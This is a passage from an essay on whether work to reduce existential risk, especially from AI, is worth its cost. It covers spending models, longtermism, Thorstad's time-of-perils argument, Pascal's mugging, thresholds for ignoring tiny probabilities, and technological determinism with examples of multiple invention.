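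In Jones's full model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a decade, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Without any safety spending, the risk is 1%. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. With these baseline assumptions and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

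He then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The runs with zero spending mostly combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Starting from the baseline, the best level of spending falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

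But the 15.8% figure doesn't fit the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. After allowing for ageing and discounting, Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of income, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The mismatch appears to come from the units, because the equation compares the value of a life, measured in years of income, with one year of spending when the spending lasts for ten.

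Correcting this has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The best level of spending then falls to zero at Jones's baseline risk of 1%, and even the first dollar is worth spending only if the risk is above roughly 2.4%. In the corrected model, the best level is 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, which is about the median answer among AI researchers, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. The averages from the ten million runs are too high for the same reason. Jones's argument can still justify very large budgets without appealing to future generations, but only for people who think the danger is several times greater than he assumed. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

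### Adding future generations

These calculations count only people now alive. Human extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and their number could be enormous. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. One microdoom is then worth ten billion lives. A career that averts one microdoom saves lives for a tenth of a cent each, and a career that averts only a hundredth of a microdoom saves them for ten cents each.

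Those numbers are small because they leave out space. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom estimates that the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10^23 people at once. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. If the stars remain usable for at least a billion years, one percent of that time is at least ten million years.

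In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) generalize this kind of reasoning. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. Their argument doesn't require confidence that humanity will last. Even a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, gives an expected 10^14 future people. When they allow for some chance of space settlement or digital minds, they think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.

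A large future matters this much only if later lives count as much as present ones. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, however, discounts future benefits. At 3% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of a life today, so the far future barely affects the total. Few philosophers would defend that as a judgement about what a person is worth. Economists have other reasons to discount, such as the return money could earn elsewhere, but those reasons apply more clearly to money than to lives.

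A more disputed premise is that creating additional happy people is good, not only making people happy. Someone who rejects it can agree that extinction would be terrible for those it kills and still deny that people who never exist have lost anything. Greaves and MacAskill offer these readers a second argument. Southan (2022) explains that they assume the future population will be large whatever we do, and look for ways to improve those people's lives. This gives a reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship but not extinction, so it supports only part of the work on existential risk.

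The argument also depends on people alive today being able to make a lasting difference. Preventing extinction seems an easy way to do that, since extinction is permanent. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents per expected life saved. But surviving one danger gains us billions of years only if nothing else kills us soon afterwards.

### If every century is dangerous

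The philosopher David Thorstad accepts nearly all of the moral premises and attacks the assumption that survival now leads to a long future. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. Call the value of the whole future V. With probability 1 − r we survive this century, gain v, and face the same prospects again. Now suppose we cut this century's risk, and only this century's, by a fraction f:

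Value of the future: V = (1 − r)(v + V), so V = v(1 − r)/r.

Gain from the cut: f·r × (v + V) = f·r × v/r = f·v.

The f·r on the second line is the extra chance of surviving this century, and v + V is the value of surviving. A higher risk increases f·r and decreases v + V by the same factor, so r cancels. The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% in every century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. Halving this century's risk gains half a century's value in both cases, and removing it entirely gains only one century's value.

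Reducing risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the lasting risk is high. A one-point reduction is worth 0.01·v/r, which is half a century if the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. This is a problem for the argument that the work is urgent because the risk is high. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but if it stays high, the people saved will probably not survive for long.

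If the thirty researchers lower this century's risk from 10% to 9.9%, and every later century also carries a 10% risk, they gain a hundredth of a century's value. With ten billion lives in a century, that is 100 million lives, about 12 times the eight million they save when we count only people now alive. If we instead assume Bostrom's billion-year future, the same reduction saves ten trillion lives. In Thorstad's model, the far future strengthens the case for their work but no longer outweighs everything else.

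The conclusion holds up fairly well under other assumptions. Suppose the risk is 20% per century. If centuries grow steadily more valuable, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5 centuries. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century still gains only five-ninths of a century. The gains become huge when value grows and risk is low in every century. With a risk of 0.2% per century and value growing with the square of time, cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth is worth about 50,000 centuries.

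### The time of perils

Ord and many others who work on existential risk think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when technology is dangerous and we haven't learned to manage it. If we get through it, they expect the risk to drop to a very low level and stay there.

This changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose the perils last N centuries and the risk in each later century is s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f then gains roughly f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1) × v/s, where (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period and v/s is about what the safe future is worth. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

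| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Bostrom's figure requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be tiny. His billion years contain ten million centuries, so the later risk has to be about one in ten million per century or less, which is a thousand times lower than the lowest risk in the table.

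Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a drop and finds each too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that they never explain how wisdom would lower the risk by so much. Greater unity, for example, would lead countries to count the benefits of safety to everyone instead of only to their own citizens. This would multiply the benefits by about 25 for the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, but by less than seven for India and China, which each have more than 15%.

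Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise, economic argument. As people get richer, another television matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they shift money from consumption to safety, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this the best argument for the time of perils. His main objection is that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model. That fits climate change better than AI or engineered organisms, where the danger comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. And Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend their money optimally, but each real country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

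Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total existential risk at one in six, so removing natural risks would barely change the total. Settlement may not protect people from a hostile AI system, which could presumably follow them to Mars.

This list omits the reason that probably persuades most people in the AI safety community. They expect advanced AI either to destroy humanity or to give it the means to manage every later danger, and both could happen this century. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too large for one paper. When Harris published a summary of the paper, one reader complained that this left out the main reason anyone believes in the time of perils. Another thought Thorstad was right to stick to the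 academic literature, and called the idea of an aligned, godlike AI that fixes everything forever "severely unproven". Both have a point. It is a lot to assume that an AI system could remove all other risks for millions of years and stay safe itself for all that time. But a case against the time of perils that omits AI can't settle the question for people whose whole concern is AI.

Reducing risk can have a large expected value even if a safe future is unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that Thorstad is right and the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that this high risk lasts only two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries in the optimistic case, and so about 160 on average. Nearly all of that average comes from the case with a 1% chance. Thorstad's model therefore shows that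 a very large expected value has to come from the chance of a safe future, not that the expected value is small. Anyone who relies on that value has to say how likely a safe future is.

### Which conclusions need the far future?

The break-even of 0.22 to 0.35 microdooms doesn't count the far future, and neither does Shulman and Thornley's case for a larger government budget. They think governments should leave the far future out, because a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. This is what they mean by saying that the longtermist argument "overshoots".

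They also expect a government to lose little by ignoring it. The best ways to prevent extinction are mostly good ways to save people now alive, and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of spread would lower the risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same laboratories would lower the risk by only a quarter of a point.

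The claim that existential risk matters more than everything else does not hold up. If only existing people count, Bostrom's 2003 paper puts extinction in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and says that people should choose between these causes according to where they can do the most. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal form of the view, and leave open whether longtermism calls for much larger investments. The minimal form may be all that a newcomer needs to justify joining a field of a few thousand people.

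Counting only people now alive also changes which risks take priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that such a war permanently ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore much more attractive on this view. Refuges in which a few thousand people could survive and rebuild lose much of their appeal, because they would save almost no one alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges with whatever citizens are willing to give for the sake of later generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

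The two views differ most over slowing technology down. To Bostrom's utilitarian, a delay of a few decades matters little compared with any reduction in risk, but people now alive could miss cures that would have saved them. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth from AI. If AI only raises incomes, fairly cautious people should accept 2% or less. If it also halves death rates, the same people should accept about 25%. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths. If we count only people now alive, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives. The reduction needed is somewhat smaller if we count years of life, since most of those who die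 are old.

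## Is it reasonable to act on a very small chance of making a difference?

If thirty researchers lower a risk from 10% to 9.9%, each has, on average, a 1 in 30,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Each will almost certainly spend a career on work that makes no difference to whether it happens. Expected value calculations treat such small probabilities the same way as large ones. Mathematicians have worried about this for three centuries. In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero.

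### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named the modern version of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. You are almost sure he is lying, but he can always name a larger number, and the number can grow much faster than your doubts. Yudkowsky uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of exponents with that many 3s. The new threat is only one symbol longer, so it is hard to argue that it is trillions of times less likely to be true.

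Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet, which Pascal values at about one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in ten quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could refuse the mugger if he put the chance of the mugger keeping his promise at exactly zero. But then no evidence, however strong, could ever change his mind.

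In a later version, Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint. He explains that a secret group is preparing a deadly disease, and that the brewery also develops vaccines but can't pay its electricity bill. Someone who maximises expected value has a good reason to refuse, because the same few pounds would be more likely to help if they went to people who study pandemics. Pascal can therefore refuse the stranger, but by the same reasoning he should give the money to the researchers.

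### Is research on existential risk a mugging?

At a conference on charity at Google in 2015, people told the journalist Dylan Matthews that even a minute reduction in the risk from AI does more good than fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. In a Vox article, partly reproduced in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", such as paying a wizard who promises to save humanity for a small fee. He also doubted that anyone could tell a useful donation from one whose effect was dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) called the argument a "sleight of hand" that appeals to its believers' narcissism and brings some of them an income. The charges about narcissism and income may be true of some people, but they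 have no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Matthews in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that people write down such tiny probabilities too easily. Anyone who gives something a one in a trillion trillion chance is claiming to be almost perfectly certain that it won't happen, and few people know enough about AI to be that sure.

Starting from the size of the risk gives a less arbitrary number. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, assumes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from AI within a century and that spending $1 billion on safety would remove a hundredth of that risk. The $1 billion then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance. If the risk is 5%, the median answer among AI researchers, the $1 billion has a 1 in 2,000 chance. Matthews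 was right that somebody has to make these inputs up, since nobody has measured how much $1 billion reduces the risk. But people who disagree about the inputs usually differ by factors of tens or thousands, which is far less than a difference of dozens of zeroes.

Many people who work on existential risk answer that the probabilities aren't tiny for the community as a whole. Yudkowsky himself thinks they should not argue from low probabilities of large effects, because some ways of reducing the risk have at least a medium chance of working. But a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't give the community a 10% chance of preventing one. The thirty researchers together have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and Kosonen's cautious figure for $1 billion is a hundred times smaller. Both are far larger than the chance that a mugger has magic powers, but they are still small. An individual, who decides only for themselves,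 has only a share of that chance.

Research also differs from the mugging in how the odds change as more people take part. If a billion people paid the mugger, the chance that any of them got the promised reward would barely rise, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. Adding researchers usually raises the chance that one of them finds something useful, though not in proportion, because they may all fail if the problem has no solution.

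### The devil's tickets

Refusing all long shots is harder to defend than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so every swap looks like a good deal. After 693 swaps, the chance of getting any extra years has fallen to a half. After about 10,300, it is 1 in 30,000, the same as for one of the thirty researchers. After 50,000, it is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

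Any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features. It is reckless if a large enough prize can always make a gamble better than a sure good, however tiny the chance of winning. It is timid if at some point it stops being worthwhile to accept a lower chance of a larger prize, no matter how much larger the prize is or how small the drop in probability. It is intransitive if each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Someone who made every swap and then paid to get the first ticket back could repeat the cycle forever.

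Recklessness is almost the same thing as fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough good can outweigh any sure modest good. Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism unless there is an upper limit to how good an outcome can be. This has some strange results. Suppose a game pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite but every prize is finite, so someone maximising expected value would give back any prize for another turn. A reckless person who accepts a few other mild principles will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A civilisation of such people might neglect to build a utopia because it was spending nearly everything on a search for infinite value, even though it was almost sure the search would fail.

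Timidity has problems too. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. The first change to the prize makes a win save 10,000 lives 99 times in 100, and 999 lives otherwise. Each later change multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one life off the smaller one. After 1,000 changes, a win saves 10^1003 lives 99 times in 100 and nobody otherwise, so the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. In some case of this kind, timid people must deny that the final ticket is better than the first, even though every change was an obvious improvement.

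Their choices can also depend on distant places they can't affect. If there is a limit to how good the universe can be, and happy people in other galaxies already bring it close to that limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses problems like these to defend fanaticism. He compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. He argues that people who always choose to save the one life must sometimes let their choice depend on irrelevant facts, such as what happened in the ancient Indus Valley. Before reading a history book, they may even choose to save the one life while knowing that they would prefer the gamble whatever they learned from the book.

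Russell (2021) weakens this defence in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* by showing that ignoring distant events conflicts with another attractive principle, stochastic dominance. This principle favours one gamble over another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Fanatics who accept the principle can't always ignore distant events either, so the problem isn't unique to timid people.

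Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept and leave the question open. They add that people who reject recklessness may still act recklessly if they give a reckless theory some small chance of being right and weigh moral theories by expected value, because the enormous values it assigns will determine the result.

But none of this makes the thirty researchers reckless. Being reckless means accepting any chance, however small, if the payoff is large enough. A person could refuse the devil's offers once the chance fell to one in a billion and still accept a 1 in 30,000 chance of saving eight billion people.

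### Which chances are small enough to ignore?

The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks that people may ignore very small chances altogether. His own threshold is roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion, the chance of a fair coin landing tails about fifty times in a row, and he treats anything less likely as if it couldn't happen. Part of his reasoning is that people live only once, and someone who gives up something valuable for such a small chance will almost certainly get nothing in return. He doesn't think everyone has to use the same threshold.

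Earlier writers were willing to ignore much larger chances. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon thought reasonable people ignore a chance of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. The mathematician Condorcet set his threshold at 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. The table compares the three thresholds with the chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival, using Kosonen's estimates for the donations.

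| Who acts | Chance of making the difference | Ignored by Buffon? | Ignored by Condorcet? | Ignored by Monton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the thirty researchers | 1 in 30,000 | Yes | No | No |
| A researcher who averts one microdoom | 1 in 1 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| A donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| A donor who gives $10,000 to pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
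| A donor who gives $10,000 to asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With any sharp threshold, a tiny difference in probability can decide whether a chance counts at all. Someone who follows Buffon would pay nothing for a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving eight billion people but a great deal for a 1 in 9,999 chance.

It is also unclear what counts as one outcome. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is tiny, as it is for every other hour. Someone who ignores tiny chances could therefore ignore any danger by dividing the future finely enough. One solution is to rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the two extreme ends. Kosonen argues that this method wouldn't ignore human extinction, because the future has a fair chance of being better than extinction and a fair chance of containing enough suffering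 to be worse.

Dismissing the researchers' work therefore requires ignoring the small chance that a particular person's work will prevent a catastrophe, not just the small chance that a catastrophe will happen.

### Thirty people who all stay at home

Suppose all thirty researchers adopt Buffon's threshold. Each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, treats that chance as zero and takes another job. Nobody does the work, and the risk stays at 10%. Yet together they had a 1 in 1,000 chance, which all of them would have considered worth taking.

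In a more extreme example from Kosonen, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it, and if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Firing has a small downside, so operators who ignore tiny chances won't fire, and the asteroid hits.

She concludes that people who ignore small chances can look at the chance that the whole group will make a difference, but then they no longer have a reason to dismiss work on existential risk. If they instead look only at their own chances, they must accept that their rule leads to disasters they all wanted to prevent and could have prevented.

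If they look at the group, they have to decide who belongs to it. If the thirty researchers count themselves in pairs, each pair has a 1 in 15,000 chance, so they all still stay at home. If they count themselves in teams of five, each team has a 1 in 6,000 chance, so all thirty go to work, even though the danger and the research are the same. If they include everyone who will ever face a similar choice, the combined chance may be so high that they can never ignore anything. Even the group's chance may not be high enough, since Kosonen's cautious figure of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion is below Buffon's threshold.

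A reader of a short *Summary* of Kosonen's paper asked why the group's chance should matter to an individual. People who want the best results should compare the options they have, and no researcher can choose what the other twenty-nine will do. Kosonen offers several answers. One is that people might have a duty to follow rules that would work well if everyone followed them. Another is that a person's choice might be evidence of what similar people will choose. If all thirty have read the same arguments and think alike, one who decides not to take part for this reason should expect others to do the same. That is plausible for a small group with similar training, but less so for a newcomer who is unlike the others.

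People who don't ignore small chances don't need any of these answers. For them, a 1 in 30,000 chance of saving eight billion people is worth about 267,000 lives in expectation, whether or not the other researchers take part, as long as their absence doesn't change what one person can achieve. The group problem is therefore an argument against ignoring small chances, but it isn't evidence that any particular group's chance is as high as 1 in 1,000.

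### One vote in 60 million

Voters accept much smaller chances than these. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 presidential election in the United States. For each state, they multiplied the chance that its electoral votes would be needed to win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. They put the chance at about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in a few closely contested states, such as New Mexico and Virginia.

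Voting can be worth the trouble even when one vote is very unlikely to decide the election. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in all. A one in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $500, and a one in 10 million chance is worth $3,000. That justifies an hour's effort for a voter who cares about other people, but not for one who cares only about their own $100.

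Each of the thirty researchers has a 1 in 30,000 chance of making a difference, which is 2,000 times the average voter's chance. But a vote takes about an hour and a career takes about 80,000. Spread over a career, the researcher's chance is 1 in 2.4 billion per hour, one-fortieth of the voter's. Which of them has the lower chance therefore depends on whether we count the whole career or a single hour. Neither figure is much use without the stakes. If eight billion lives are at stake, each hour of the researcher's work still saves more than three lives in expectation.

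The evidence is much better for voting than for research, because Gelman and his colleagues could use polls and past election results, while there is no record of prevented extinctions from which to estimate a researcher's chance. Research can also do harm, just as voters can back the worse candidate. Still, the comparison shows that a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to act on. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* also makes the comparison with voting, and criticizes the use of the term for any high-stakes decision, even when the probability isn't small.

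In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) surveys ways to handle small chances and reaches a similar conclusion. He finds it difficult to reject the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to put existential risk above everything else if the chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion.

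### Wanting to be the one who makes the difference

Some people accept the expected-value calculation and still prefer to pay for malaria nets. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give away. She believes that preventing extinction has the higher expected value, but her money has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of making the difference, so she would almost certainly achieve next to nothing. If she gives to a global health charity instead, she will probably do some good.

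Evie is averse to risk in the difference she makes herself. She therefore favours safer causes, preferring a modest benefit that is nearly certain to a huge one that is very unlikely, even if the huge one is worth more on average. Someone who is averse to risk in how the world turns out might well choose differently, because money spent on preventing catastrophes is a kind of insurance for the world.

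A coin toss shows how wanting to be sure of making a difference can lead someone to choose the worse option for the world. If Evie does nothing, the world will be worth 10 units after heads and 0 after tails. Option A adds 10 units in both cases, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing after heads and 21 after tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. Both options give an even chance of 10, and otherwise B gives 21 where A gives 20, so B is better for the world by stochastic dominance. But if Evie dislikes risk about her own impact enough, she will choose A, which is sure to add 10 units. Greaves and colleagues conclude that a purely benevolent person would not have her preferences.

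People like Evie can also do worse as a group. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but causes some small harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both donors are cautious and choose the safe project, they save four lives and do a little harm twice. If both take the risk, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm.

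This second objection is weaker for the thirty researchers, because their projects aren't opposites. If the danger never appears, or if nobody can make very capable AI safe, all thirty will have worked for nothing. The coin toss doesn't depend on how other people's projects turn out, so that objection still applies.

People may also prefer known odds to unknown ones. Trials have tested malaria nets, but the chance that a research project will prevent a catastrophe is mostly guesswork. Greaves and colleagues show that this preference can also lead to worse results: two people who each avoid uncertainty about their own effect can together save fewer lives than they could have.

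They suspect that many people who choose safer causes want their lives to be meaningful and don't want to look back on a career that changed nothing. They don't claim that this wish is always wrong, since morality may involve more than benevolence. But they find it odd to seek meaning through benevolence and then choose the option that is worse for everyone else. A researcher who expects to lose heart after ten years without visible results has a better reason to choose safer work, because quitting would also lower the chance of success.

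### When the far future depends on minute probabilities

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who studies longtermism, models how our influence on future generations fades. Each year there is some chance, r, that an event beyond our control will cancel the effect of what we did. For example, a later disaster might destroy the civilisation we had saved.

If civilisation stays the same size and each year has value v, the expected value of saving it is about v/r, much as in Thorstad's model. If it spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the expected value is proportional to 1/r^4. Dividing r by 10 then multiplies the expected value by 10,000 instead of 10.

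Suppose we are almost certain that r is 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly 10% per century, but allow a one-in-a-million chance that r is only 1 in a million per year. If civilisation stays the same size, this unlikely possibility adds about a thousandth to the expected value. If civilisation spreads through space, it contributes a million times as much expected value as the almost certain one.

Tarsney finds that the case for putting the far future first is robust for people who simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minute probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, the advantage of long-term work over short-term work depends heavily on those probabilities. In the space settlement example, nearly all the value of one researcher's work comes from the case in which that person prevents the catastrophe and r is also 1 in a million. The chance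 of both is about 1 in 30 billion. A researcher who counts only people alive today can rely on the original 1 in 30,000.

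## Does technology follow its course whatever anyone does?

Every estimate so far depends on the assumption that researchers can change what happens. Technological determinism is the view that people's choices do little to alter the course of technology. If that is right, the thirty researchers' chance of preventing a catastrophe could be close to zero, however good they are.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case for determinism. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can divert but not stop. Their evidence is that inventors working separately often produce the same thing at about the same time, that isolated societies end up with similar technologies, and that bans fail when a technology has no good substitute. They conclude that someone will inevitably build AI that replaces human workers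 completely, and that we should be glad. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it false. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and they end by inviting software engineers to join it.

### Inventions with more than one inventor

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that it was normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones, and accounts still disagree about which lawyer reached the patent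 office first.

Merton had collected 261 examples by 1961, but a list of examples can't show how common the pattern is. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter looked for other attempts at each of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had at least described a design that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one person succeeded or nearly did. The patent scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Potter's rate is high, but well short of that.

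Potter's list came from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions that changed history, and important problems attract more inventors than minor ones. For inventions in general, Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* tentatively estimates an 8% chance that someone else will reinvent a given invention within ten years. Safety researchers working on a problem that everyone considers urgent are therefore probably easier to replace than those working on one that few people have noticed.

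The pattern of multiple discovery also suggests that inventions often come late. Kevin Kelly's *Convergence*, a chapter of his 2010 book on technology, reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton counted the discoverers in 1,546 cases and found that the numbers followed a Poisson distribution, as we would expect if discoveries happened at random. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are nearly interchangeable. But if discoveries are random, some possible ones will have no discoverer for a while. Suppose each invention that has become possible gets an average of m independent successes within a few years. The chance that it gets none is e^(−m), and the chance that it gets exactly one is m·e^(−m). To match Potter's 38%, m has to be about 0.89, which means that nobody succeeds at 41% of the possible inventions in that time.

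The real share is probably lower, because people drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, which hides many near-multiples. Still, some inventions arrive long after they become possible. An essay by Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose ingredients had all existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put them together.

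Removing one inventor changes little when there is a close rival. In 70% of the patent disputes in a study Kelly cites, both sides had a working model within a year of each other. Those cases resemble that of Ana, the imaginary researcher whose rivals were a year behind her. But patent disputes only arise when there is a rival, so we can't use the study to estimate how often an inventor has none.

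Multiple discovery is weaker evidence that the form an invention takes is inevitable. Kelly thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable but its details were not. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. During the Second World War, six isolated teams worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Four treated it as mere theory, and only one built an atomic bomb.

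### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, the number zero, money and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply written for the Cosmos Institute, lists differences instead of similarities. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but wheelbarrows don't need animals. Techniques can also disappear. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the stars in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century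 AD.

Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, points out that the argument from similarity can be circular. If "civilisation" means a society with writing, stone monuments and an army, then all civilisations have them by definition. Cahokia, a large and hierarchical society in North America, had no writing. The surviving evidence is also misleading, since archaeologists find stone buildings everywhere partly because stone doesn't burn. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned them down.

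These cases refute the claim that every society develops roughly the same technologies in the same order. They are less useful for predicting how AI will develop, because companies and governments today watch each other closely and copy what works. The Aztecs did things their own way only until the Spanish arrived, and the Spanish conquered them two years later.

### Technologies that people gave up

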